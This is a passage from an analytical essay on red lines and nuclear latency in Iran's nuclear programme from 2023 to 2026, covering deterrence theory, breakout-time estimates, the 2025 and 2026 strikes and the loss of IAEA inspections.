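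It is also hard to judge how serious the threat was. Another Israeli official was sure the Iranians had "totally internalized" it. Israel was meanwhile asking Washington to speed up delivery of four refuelling aircraft it needed for such a strike, and hoped to have some by the end of 2024. By June 2023, according to Noronha, Israeli officials were publicly naming 90 percent after all.

The American warning was about enrichment to 90 percent from the start. US officials passed it to an Iranian delegation in Oman in May 2023 through Omani officials, who carried messages between separate rooms, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2023). A US official quoted in *Senior U.S. official on Iran channel* described the warnings as very clear, though he said publicly only that some steps "could lead us to a very dangerous spot".

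Iran did not go on to stockpile uranium above 60 percent, so the threats may have worked. But Iran gave up very little by complying. It could keep adding to its 60 percent stock, and could at any time produce weapons-grade material with only about a week of further enrichment.

### What Iran could not give back

Iran could have diluted or exported its uranium and dismantled its centrifuges, as it had after 2015, but its engineers would have kept what they had learned. The Arms Control Association therefore distinguishes the breaches of 2019, which mostly revived old activities, from the later ones, which gave Iran new knowledge. Before the deal, Iran had not mastered 60 percent enrichment or used its better centrifuges on a large scale. During the later breaches, it also learned to arrange cascades so that they could switch between enrichment levels more quickly.

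Iran's advanced centrifuges matter most for any future limit. If each does about 6 SWU a year, five cascades of 170 machines can do the work of all 5,060 first-generation centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed. By May 2023 Iran had installed 28 cascades of advanced models in the main plant at Natanz alone. Even if Iran gave them all up, it would still know how to make and run them, and could rebuild faster than it could have in 2015. The Arms Control Association therefore thought it highly unlikely that a new agreement could restore a 12-month breakout time, even with limits similar to those in the 2015 deal.

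Uncertainty about how many centrifuges Iran had also grew. The IAEA concluded in 2023 that it could not reconstruct a continuous record of centrifuge production since February 2021. If Iran returned to the deal, inspectors would have to start a new count, and they could not rule out that Iran had made far more centrifuges than they had seen.

Iran was more restrained about uranium metal, which it would need for a bomb core. By August 2021 it had produced some metal enriched to 20 percent. But a new production line at Isfahan, ready since November 2021, still had no uranium in it in February 2023. Iran may have been avoiding the activities that would look most like making a weapon, although inspectors could only vouch for the places they visited.

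Once Iran was enriching to 60 percent, the next level that other governments recognized as a limit was 90 percent. This limit was late, since 98 percent of the enrichment work came before it. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, Iran would far more likely have enriched to 90 percent before making a bomb than used its 60 percent uranium directly. The limits after that concerned the weapon itself.

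### Proposals for a new red line

In December 2021, Brewer and Miller wanted the Biden administration to decide which Iranian nuclear advances were unacceptable and worth threatening force to prevent. Biden had promised that Iran would never get a nuclear weapon "on my watch", and his envoy, Robert Malley, had said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort". Neither man had specified which act would lead to an attack.

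Altman and Miller were wary of waiting until Iran began building a weapon, since inspectors do not track that work. The other possible red lines also look weak by their criteria. Breakout time is an estimate, so a limit of, say, one month would be arbitrary and open to dispute, and Iran had roughly reached it by late 2021. A cap on advanced centrifuges could not be verified once inspectors lost access to the workshops. Inspectors could easily detect 90 percent enrichment at a known plant, but that limit would come very late, and Iran could stockpile 60 percent uranium without crossing it or finish enriching at a secret plant.

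Two proposals published on 29 August 2024 tried to avoid this by making the threat less specific. Both came from groups that favour a hard policy towards Iran. Noronha, writing for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, wanted Congress to authorize force in advance. Stricker and Dubowitz of FDD have since argued in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress* that the United States should never let Iran restart enrichment.

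Noronha recommended a public red line that was "firm but not overly precise", so that Iran would understand what kind of activity was unacceptable without learning exactly how far it could go. American and Israeli leaders would keep a more exact version private, which he thought would stop them from gradually getting used to each Iranian advance. His possible triggers included 90 percent enrichment, the conversion of highly enriched uranium to metal, work on detonators, the discovery of a secret plant and the expulsion of inspectors.

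He acknowledged that any red line appears to legitimize what falls short of it, which is awkward when the United States requires partners such as the United Arab Emirates to forgo enrichment entirely. He also acknowledged that Iran might cross the line while American or Israeli forces were busy elsewhere. He thought the threat should come only after a clear record of using force against other Iranian provocations. If so, much of the deterrence would come from that record rather than from the red line.

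FDD thought the focus on 90 percent was far too narrow. It listed about two dozen other advances, including enrichment plants deeper underground, computer models of a nuclear explosion, and practice at shaping bomb parts from a substitute metal such as titanium. FDD wanted Biden to threaten force if Iran took "additional decisive steps" towards a bomb, without having to say publicly which steps he meant.

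A vague threat gives Iran no exact figure to stay just under. But Iran may also conclude that the president has not decided what he would fight over, and the president can more easily let an advance pass because nobody can prove that it crossed the line. Noronha's private red line would help stop leaders from letting advances pass only if they stuck to it when no one else could hold them to it.

FDD also conceded that the United States was unlikely to respond to each small advance with the force it had implied it would use if Iran enriched to 90 percent. FDD therefore wanted graduated responses, including sanctions, cyberattacks and military exercises, each of which should harm Iran more than the advance had helped it. Adelman had made a similar argument in 1986, when he proposed pausing arms sales to Pakistan. Iran's record is discouraging for this approach, since it had responded to earlier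 censures and sabotage by expanding its programme, and FDD itself thought that Iran's ties with Russia and oil sales to China had weakened sanctions.

FDD cited the American strikes of February 2024 as evidence that stronger action works. Iran's allies had attacked US forces in Iraq and Syria more than 160 times in the 17 weeks before the strikes, and only twice in the 23 weeks after. FDD acknowledged that the attacks later resumed. A rocket attack is also an obvious event that a government can answer the same day, unlike a slowly growing stock of uranium.

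FDD reported that David Albright thought Iran was less likely to enrich to 90 percent before January 2025 than to advance in other ways, because the limit was clear and inspectors could monitor it. If he was right, the red line deterred Iran from enriching to 90 percent but left it free to build up its stock below that level. Noronha wanted policymakers to consider how much 60 percent uranium was too much. In May 2024 Iran had 142.1 kg, enough for three bombs.

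## October 2023–June 2025: what being close to a bomb gained Iran

Anyone who plans to enforce a red line needs to know whether Iran's large stock of 60 percent enriched uranium made an attack on it less likely. If a state becomes harder to attack as it nears a bomb, the threat of attack may no longer be credible by the time the state crosses a late limit, such as 90 percent enrichment. If nearing a bomb instead makes an attack more likely, a state that advances gradually runs a growing risk even when each step goes unpunished. Political scientists had argued about this for years before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Iran then spent twenty months in a regional conflict that tested both views.

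### What the statistics show

The main statistical evidence that latency deters comes from *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015). Fuhrmann and Tkach listed every plant they could find, from 1939 to 2012, for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. They found 241 in 31 countries, ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons. They counted a country as latent if it had no nuclear weapons but was running at least one such plant, even a laboratory. They then added latency to an existing statistical model of military disputes between 1945 and 2000. Each observation is one country's conduct towards another in one year, so Iraq's conduct towards Iran in 1980 is one observation and Iran's towards Iraq is another.

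A latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to become the target of a dispute when the model's other variables were set at their averages. The result held when Fuhrmann and Tkach controlled for whether a country was actively trying to build a bomb. Latent countries also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but this finding was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment. Fuhrmann and Tkach called their results preliminary and did not claim that latency caused the difference.

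Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, used a different design to study violent disputes and found no significant link between latency and being a target. However, latent states were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes. They concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence", and they expected the enrichment programme Iran kept under the 2015 deal to do the country more harm than good.

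Both findings could be right, because Fuhrmann and Tkach counted minor disputes as well as violent ones, and latency might discourage the minor ones without preventing the violent ones. A later entry in the database they used, for example, records Russian military planes briefly entering Japanese airspace in 2006. But if latency works by making other countries fear a new nuclear power, it should matter most in serious disputes, because a country is far more likely to build a bomb after an invasion than after an airspace violation.

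The dataset also contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. It pairs each latent country with every other country every year, so Japan alone supplies thousands of observations. Fuhrmann and Tkach adjusted for repeated observations of the same pair of countries, but not of the same target. Countries also don't become latent at random. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta 2019) found that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity drive states to acquire latency, while energy needs generally do not. A rich American ally might have avoided attack even without latency, and a statistical model can only roughly adjust for that.

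Researchers also disagree about which countries to count. Earlier estimates of the number of latent states ranged from 34 to 69, and one index gave Colombia and Peru its top score for 2001, although neither could make bomb material. Counting countries with enrichment or plutonium facilities is better, but it puts a country with a small laboratory in the same category as one that is days from having the uranium for a bomb. The dispute data end in 2000, before Iran was running centrifuges at Natanz.

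Averages across all disputes may also not show what happens to the most advanced programmes. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, found only 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered a preventive attack on a rival's nuclear plants. Latency could reduce ordinary disputes while making this rare kind of attack more likely.

### How latency is supposed to deter

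Fuhrmann later acknowledged that neither study had identified the conditions under which latency deters, so neither was necessarily a fair test. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, tries to supply those conditions. He starts from three ways in which a state without a bomb might frighten an attacker:

- **Deterrence by proliferation.** The state threatens to build nuclear weapons if another state attacks it. In 1977 a Yugoslav general warned that his country would do this, and added that the decision depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".
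- **Deterrence by delayed attack.** The state could build a bomb during a war and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which US military intelligence judged in 1999 could have a weapon within a year.
- **Deterrence by doubt.** The attacker suspects that the state already has a bomb. Before the ground war of 1991, the American commander in the Gulf feared that Iraq might have one. It did not.

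All three share the weakness that the punishment may come late or not at all. An attacker can hope to destroy the plants or overthrow the government first, and a leader may care little about harm that will fall on a successor. Others may also doubt the threat, because building a bomb is expensive and likely to bring sanctions on the state that does it. Raising the subject may even provoke the attack that the state wants to prevent.

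Fuhrmann thinks three conditions improve a state's odds of benefiting from nuclear latency. The state must be known to have the means to make fissile material, which shortens the time it would need to build a bomb. The stakes must be high enough to make a decision to build one believable. And the state must show restraint, so that others believe it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. Deterrence by proliferation requires this restraint, because others have no reason to hold back if the bomb is coming anyway. Even when all three conditions are met, he expects the benefits to be small and unreliable.

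He also expects states generally to gain influence as they get closer to a bomb. Tristan Volpe instead expects influence to peak and then fall. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) describes how some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to acquire the bomb, while many others failed. Volpe puts the "sweet spot" at the ability to produce fissile material. A state with less than that has trouble making its threat believable, and one with much more has trouble convincing others that it will keep its promise to stop.

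By 2023 Iran was well past the sweet spot. It was what the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a "hard hedger", a state with many of the pieces of a weapons programme in place. It could make weapons-grade uranium, had done theoretical work on a weapon, had missiles, and was publicly debating whether to build the bomb. It lacked little except a political decision, which foreign governments could not observe directly.

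Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist, doubted that latency could deter. In the 1980s and 1990s, some writers proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. Waltz called such "virtual" arsenals "at best a shaky deterrent" because he expected states to rush to rearm in a crisis, since whoever finished first would have a temporary advantage. His argument assumed that no state had assembled weapons. Iran's main opponents already had them (Israel does not officially admit it), so they had no need to race, but they could still fear acting too late to stop Iran from building its own.

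### The first six months

*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, published in the Texas National Security Review in June 2026, tests these ideas on Iran. Its author, Eric Brewer, is a former US intelligence analyst who wrote about red lines for Iran with Nicholas Miller in 2021. He argues that Iran's leaders saw the nuclear programme as an asset until about April 2024 and then increasingly as a vulnerability. His account of what they believed is partly inference, because he relies on public statements, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials.

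At the start of the war Iran wanted to avoid another censure by the IAEA's board and to have allied militias attack American forces without provoking retaliation against Iran itself. It did fairly well at both. The United States declined to seek a censure in November 2023 and again in March 2024, and talked its European partners out of seeking one. Western diplomats said it feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and escalating in the region. The militias attacked American forces 19 times in ten days before the United States first hit back, and more than 60 times before it struck militias inside Iraq.

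Iran grew bolder. As soon as the November board meeting ended without a censure, it sped up its production of 60 percent uranium, which it had slowed earlier that year under an informal understanding with Washington. It also went back to connecting centrifuges in the way that had probably contributed to the 84 percent particles. When an interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, in January 2024 whether it was time to make nuclear weapons, he replied that Iran had already achieved "such deterrence" without them. His predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Iran had all the scientific components and technology. "It's like having all the parts to build a car," he added, in the version quoted by War on the Rocks.

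There is a good case that latency protected Iran from censure in these months, and a weaker one that it protected Iran from retaliation for militia attacks. Iran had explicitly threatened to expand its programme if the board censured it, and Western officials gave this as a reason for holding back. But the Biden administration would have wanted to avoid a regional war regardless of Iran's nuclear capability, and it needed time to move forces into place. Brewer accordingly calls Washington an "easy target" for this kind of deterrence. Washington's tolerance was also limited, and after a militia attack killed three American soldiers on 28 January, the United States struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on 2 February.

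Between January and March Iran slightly reduced its stock of 60 percent uranium for the first time, by diluting some of it. Western officials had warned privately that the growing stock was a serious concern and signalled that they were prepared to take stronger but unspecified action. Iran had done something similar in 2013, when it converted uranium gas into oxide as its stock approached Netanyahu's limit. This time the warning was much vaguer and the concession much smaller, too small to change breakout time. The reduction is also hard to attribute to the warning alone, because Iran had just seen the American strikes of February and faced another IAEA board meeting in March.

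### Iran's own red line

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Syria, killing seven Revolutionary Guard officers. Iran answered on 13 April with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, apparently because it expected Israel to strike them. Days later, the Guard officer responsible for protecting the sites warned that if Israel attacked them, Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine. Observers widely took this as a threat to abandon the religious ruling in which Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had banned nuclear weapons.

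Similar statements followed through May. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that if Iran's existence were threatened, "there will be no choice but to change our military doctrine". Iran had often threatened to enrich more, but Brewer finds no earlier case in which its officials said they would build nuclear weapons if another state crossed a particular line. Some of the remarks were probably coordinated, while others reflected a real argument inside the regime, in which even some reformists sympathized with building a bomb.

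Iran was now using a red line itself, and its officials could not agree on what the line was:

| Who made the threat | What would make Iran reconsider | What Israel had done by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard officer protecting the nuclear sites | Action, or even threats, against those sites | Destroyed air defences guarding one of them |
| A former Iranian official | An attack on Iranian soil | Attacked in April and October 2024 |
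| Kharrazi | A threat to Iran's existence | Probably nothing that Iran saw this way |

Israel replied on 19 April with a small strike that destroyed air-defence equipment near a nuclear site, and said little about it publicly. Iranian officials may have concluded that their threat had worked, though the United States had also urged Israel to hold back. Israel went further in July, when it killed the political leader of Hamas, Ismail Haniyeh, while he was in Iran for the new president's inauguration. On 26 October, after a second Iranian missile attack, it bombed missile factories, air defences and a building that Iran had used for explosives tests in its old weapons programme. Iran did not announce a change of doctrine after any of these attacks.

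This looks much like salami slicing, with Israel as the advancing state, although the steps were large and Israel presumably took them for their military value, not to wear down Iran's threat. Iran had the same problem that the United States had with Pakistan in the 1980s. The only penalty Iran had named was enormous, and carrying it out would have put Iran in more danger than the attack that prompted it. Building a bomb because Israel had destroyed a few air-defence systems would have made little sense.

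Iranian officials made fewer threats as the danger increased. In October 2024, while Iran waited for Israel's reply to the second missile attack, 39 of the 290 members of parliament called for a new defence doctrine, but senior officials mostly avoided the subject. Eslami played down the chance that Iran would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, pointing out that this would need an act of parliament and 90 days' notice. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had decided that such threats invited attack. That seems likely, but by then Iran also had a more moderate president, Masoud Pezeshkian, whose government wanted talks with Europe.

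### From asset to target

Iran had relied on allied forces, missiles and its nuclear programme to deter an attack, and it lost much of the first two in about six months. In September Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese group and Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired around 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. Israeli strikes later that month destroyed twelve mixers for making solid missile fuel and all of Iran's best air-defence systems. In December Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, Iran's only state ally in the region, fell.

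Iran's success at the IAEA had already ended. In June 2024 Britain, France and Germany decided to seek a censure with or without American support, and Washington went along to avoid a split. Iran had made this easier by publicly threatening to build a bomb and refusing to resolve questions about undeclared nuclear material.

Meanwhile Iran was secretly shortening the time it would need to turn weapons-grade uranium into a bomb, which breakout time does not include. Around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgical research and work on conventional explosives, all useful for a weapon. US officials did not think Iran had decided to build one. But by July US intelligence agencies had dropped from their assessments the statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable device. In late 2024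 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began looking at ways to make a crude bomb, presumably because that would be quicker.

Brewer explains this work as a response to Iran's worsening position. His explanation fits the interest in a crude bomb better than the start of the work, which came before the April exchange and Hezbollah's collapse, when he thinks Iran's leaders were still confident. They may already have been less sure of their position than Eslami sounded, or the scientists may have been filling gaps in their knowledge for reasons unrelated to the war.

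Secret work on a weapon is a bad way to deter an adversary. It can't frighten an adversary that doesn't know about it, and one that finds out, as Israel did, has more reason to doubt that the state doing it will stay unarmed.

### Why it failed to deter an attack

Brewer judges that Iran met all of Fuhrmann's conditions and should therefore have been able to deter an attack. Iran could make fissile material, and the stakes were very high by the autumn of 2024 and potentially existential by June 2025. He adds a caveat about restraint but still counts that condition as met, because American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. Even Netanyahu, defending the June 2025 attack, estimated that Iran was a few months to a year away from a weapon.

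The judgement on restraint is open to question. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the condition is that potential attackers believe a state is content to stay unarmed. Fuhrmann suggests that a state can reassure them by avoiding overt moves towards a weapon, including explosives work that has no other use. Iran's work did have other uses, but its opponents were plainly less reassured by the summer of 2024 than they had been a year earlier. Taking any attack as proof that the attacker was not reassured would be circular. The sentence that US intelligence dropped is better evidence, because the omission came almost a year before the attack. Iran probably met the condition in 2023 but no longer did by early 2025.

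If so, Iran's failure is roughly what Fuhrmann's theory predicts for an unrestrained programme. The theory also predicts only better odds of success. His argument about preventive attacks did worse. He expected enrichment technology to make such attacks less attractive, because a state can build several plants, spread them out and bury them. He cited Fordow as an example of a buried plant, but American aircraft bombed it in June 2025.

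Carrying out the threat to build a bomb would also have taken longer than the breakout figures suggest. Netanyahu himself estimated that Iran needed months to have a weapon. Israel had very good intelligence on the programme. Brewer thinks Israel doubted Iran would try to build a bomb, and expected to detect any attempt and bomb the sites before Iran could finish. Fuhrmann describes this problem of delay, and having more uranium enriched to 60 percent did nothing to solve it.

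The loss of Hezbollah and the missiles also explains much of why Iran was attacked. Israeli leaders had talked about bombing Iran's nuclear sites since at least 2012, but held off while Hezbollah could retaliate with its rockets. Iran came within weeks of having enough material for a bomb during those years, yet it lost its protection when it lost the rockets, which suggests that the rockets had provided most of the deterrence. Brewer himself lists the weakening of Iran's allies, missiles and air defences among the reasons Israel and the United States were willing to attack.

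But Iran's weakness alone was not enough to bring an attack on its nuclear sites. In October 2024, with Hezbollah already crippled, Israel reportedly considered attacking them but chose other targets. Brewer argues that it held back because the Biden administration opposed such an attack and Israel did not want to endanger American military aid. The administration worried partly that Iran might respond by building a bomb, so latency may have protected Iran indirectly, by giving Washington a reason to restrain Israel. By June 2025 Donald Trump was president and willing to let Israel go ahead. Iran's air defences were also weaker than before the October strikes, and its weapons work had advanced. Because so much changed in eight months, nobody can say how much each change mattered. A reasonable guess is that the nuclear programme gave Israel the motive, Iran's weakness made an attack less risky,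 and the change of president removed the main obstacle.

The same difficulty applies to Brewer's broader finding that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. Iran moved closer to a bomb partly because it felt less secure. Brewer describes a cycle in which Iran relied more on the programme as its other defences failed, and this gave Israel more reason to strike. The pattern is therefore good evidence that latency failed to protect Iran, but weaker evidence that latency caused all of its troubles.

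In 2019 Whitlark and Mehta thought that other countries might imitate Iran, because it had suffered less for its nuclear program than Iraq and Syria, whose nuclear facilities had been attacked. Iran's have since been attacked too. In *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, Brewer was confident that no country would want to copy Iran's strategy. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, still thinks that latency can help Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which can make fissile material and which few people suspect of wanting a bomb. All three are also American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell whether latency was part of the reason.

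The most important fact for red lines is that Israel attacked even though Iran had not crossed the clearest one. Kharrazi said in August 2024 that Iran had so far decided not to enrich above 60 percent, and there is no sign that it had stockpiled anything higher by the following June. Brewer attributes the attack to many Iranian advances over time rather than one final provocation, and considers Iran's work on weaponization a key factor in Israel's decision. Advancing in small steps did not protect Iran once Israel responded to their combined effect, at a time when attacking carried unusually little risk.

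## June 2025–December 2026: the strikes and the loss of inspections

When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, about three times as much as a year earlier and enough for ten bombs. The figure comes from the IAEA's report to its board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the stock and estimated the rest from production records. They have not seen any of it since, so later references to Iran's 440.9 kg rely on the estimate from before the bombing.

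### The last talks

The United States and Iran held five rounds of talks that spring. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, first suggested that Iran might keep a small enrichment programme under strict monitoring. Marco Rubio and others objected, and Trump began publicly demanding that Iran give up enrichment altogether. A written American proposal in June would reportedly have let Iran enrich on a limited scale until a regional consortium took over. Khamenei ruled out both zero enrichment and any arrangement that left Iran wholly dependent on foreign fuel. This account comes from the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment* (2025), which was published the day before the attack and warned that insisting on zero enrichment would make a conflict more likely.

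The United States had made the same demand twenty years earlier. In 2005 Iran offered to limit itself to 164 centrifuges, a single cascade, and the Bush administration refused, apparently in part because it wanted Iran to have none. By May 2025 Iran had installed 125 cascades, about two-thirds of them made up of advanced centrifuges.

Iran's leaders had practical reasons for refusing as well as pride. In the 1970s the Shah invested a billion dollars in an enrichment plant in France that was to supply Iran with a tenth of its output but never delivered any enriched uranium. The United States had also left the 2015 deal, and if it left a new one after Iran had dismantled its plants, it could restore sanctions much faster than Iran could rebuild. Iran offered instead to enrich to a lower level and to deal with its highly enriched stock. The Arms Control Association thought an agreement along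 those lines could lengthen breakout time from days to three or four months.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, for the first time in nearly two decades. The decision followed a report on undeclared nuclear work at four locations. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency had clear evidence of violations but none of a current illicit programme. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing began.

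### Which limit had Iran crossed?

Iran had passed some of the declared limits long before the attack, but there is no public evidence that it had reached the ones most closely tied to a threat of force.

| Limit | Who set it | Iran's position on 12 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium | Netanyahu, publicly, 2012 | Passed years earlier |
| A stock enriched above 60 percent | Israel, privately, 2023 | No known stock |
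| Enrichment to 90 percent | United States, privately, 2023 | No known production |
| A nuclear weapon | Successive US presidents | No known weapon |
| No enrichment at all | Trump, publicly, 2025 | Enriching since 2006 |
| A deal within 60 days | Trump, 2025 | No deal |

The deadline was the only one of these that Iran had just missed. Asculai had recommended a deadline in 2012 because Iran could not creep up to it in small steps. On 13 June Trump wrote on social media that he had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and that this was day 61. But Israel started the attack, and American aircraft did not join until 22 June. The Arms Control Association still thought on 12 June that Trump wanted to avoid a war. The expired deadline may have made it easier for Israel to go ahead, but little evidence suggests that Israel was enforcing it.

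Netanyahu said Israel attacked because Iran had recently begun taking steps to turn its uranium into a weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had testified publicly to the Senate in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not authorized one. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because scientists can shorten the path to a bomb without an order to build it. Levite and Dalton think Iran had already been at the threshold for a few years, and that Israel attacked only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond it.

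Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, treats the board's finding as the start of the escalation that ended in the strikes. The finding probably strengthened Israel's diplomatic case, but both it and Iran's announcement of the Isfahan plant came only a day before an operation that must have taken far longer to prepare. The deadlock over zero enrichment may explain why Washington did not hold Israel back, as it had in October 2024, but not why Israel wanted to attack.

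Iran's weapons work is the most convincing motive for Israel's attack, though the evidence for that work is mostly secret and Israel had reason to present it in the most alarming way. If this account is right, Israel tolerated Iran's breach of a limit it had announced, then went to war over a kind of activity for which it had announced no limit.

### Measuring the threshold

"Moving beyond the threshold" is hard to use as a trigger because governments can't easily tell where a state stands. Levite and Dalton's essay, published in July 2026 after both wars, puts the threshold at three to six months from a first device. By that definition, Netanyahu's June 2025 estimate that Iran was a few months to a year away could describe either a threshold state or one that was still only hedging.

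Levite and Dalton look for five attributes in a threshold state, from fissile material to a political strategy. Outsiders can readily measure only the fissile material. Inspectors reported Iran's enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but foreign governments knew of the computer modelling and metallurgical work only through intelligence. They could watch Iran's missile tests, but had much less evidence of how its forces would handle a nuclear warhead.

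Two well-informed experts can therefore disagree in good faith. One may count the time to a crude device and the other the time to a warhead that fits on a missile, or they may give different weight to the missing parts. The programme's own scientists are not a reliable guide either. They know what they have finished, but they have never put all the parts together and may not know how much foreign sabotage has set them back.

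Levite and Dalton find that governments facing such a programme tend to procrastinate, partly in the hope of learning more. They also expect governments to reject using force to stop a state from reaching the threshold, but to keep it as an option if the state goes further. Israel's conduct until 2025 fits that pattern. However, this approach reserves governments' most serious threat for the stage they can measure least well.

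Levite and Dalton recommend improving on the count of material by asking whether each activity fits its stated purpose, whether separate activities add up to a known route to a bomb, and whether the programme has the usual features of a civilian one. Iran's large stock of 60 percent uranium failed the first test because it had no plausible civilian use. But it had failed that test for years, so Israel could have used the test to identify the programme as suspicious but not to decide when to act.

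### What the bombing destroyed

The attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA lists seven damaged facilities that had contained declared nuclear material: Fordow, two plants at Natanz, and four at Isfahan that processed uranium or made fuel. The attacks also hit an unfinished heavy-water reactor. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes satellite images of destroyed facilities that had prepared uranium for enrichment and made uranium metal, and of a damaged centrifuge factory. *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (Iran International, 2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

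The 60 percent uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency believed a significant amount of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran lost most of its known centrifuges but probably kept most of the uranium they had enriched, and the 60 percent uranium had already undergone 98 percent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

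The table shows how long a single surviving cascade would take to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It assumes 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing 6 SWU a year, and the same ideal conditions as the earlier calculations.

| Starting material | Iran's stock in June 2025, as gas | Time for one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 440.9 kg | about 6 weeks |
| 20 percent | 184.1 kg | about 5 months |
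| Up to 5 percent (calculated at 3.5) | 6,024.4 kg | about 18 months |
| Natural uranium | not applicable | more than 5 years |

With one cascade, Iran could produce the first bomb's worth of material from its 60 percent enriched uranium in six weeks and use up the whole stock in about 14 months, whereas it would need years to produce enough for one bomb if it started with no enriched uranium.

Nobody outside Iran can say whether it has such a cascade. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so they don't know how many machines Iran had made before the bombing and can't work out how many are left from the count of 22,000 destroyed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild.

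Iran could also try to make a crude bomb from the 60 percent uranium without enriching it further. It would still have to turn the gas into metal, and it has lost its known facilities for that.

### Inspectors shut out

By the end of June the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's stock for 17 months.

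In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including the bombed ones. UN sanctions returned later that month, after the United States and Iran failed to agree on restoring the 2015 deal. On 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. By February 2026 it had let inspectors into every undamaged facility that contained nuclear material, but into none of the bombed ones.

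The old Security Council resolutions, including the demand that Iran suspend all enrichment, came back with the sanctions. Zero is the clearest limit on enrichment, but a clear limit is only useful if someone can check it. Iranian officials have said that the country is no longer enriching because its plants are damaged. The IAEA cannot confirm this, so the limit has become unverifiable, in Altman and Miller's terms. The agency also cannot say the size or location of the uranium stock, or how many centrifuges Iran has.

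The agency has been studying commercial satellite images instead. In early February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. It also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not tell what the activity was for. In 2023, by contrast, inspectors discovered a change in the pipework at Fordow within five days and measured the enrichment of individual particles.

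### The war of 2026

On 27 February 2026 the IAEA reported that the United States and Iran were still negotiating and that technical talks would begin in Vienna the following week. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. According to the Associated Press (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026), the strikes killed Khamenei, whose religious ruling had banned nuclear weapons, and targeted military command sites, air defences, missile sites and airfields.

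The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). The talks had covered enrichment limits, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, according to ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran's security chief refused to send enriched uranium abroad under any deal.

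The war barely changed what inspectors knew. A Reuters report in The Korea Times (2026) found very little difference between the agency's June reports and those issued just before the fighting. In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The same step in 2006 had led to binding resolutions and sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against it, and because both have a veto on the council, the Arms Control Association (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026) judged the council unlikely to act.

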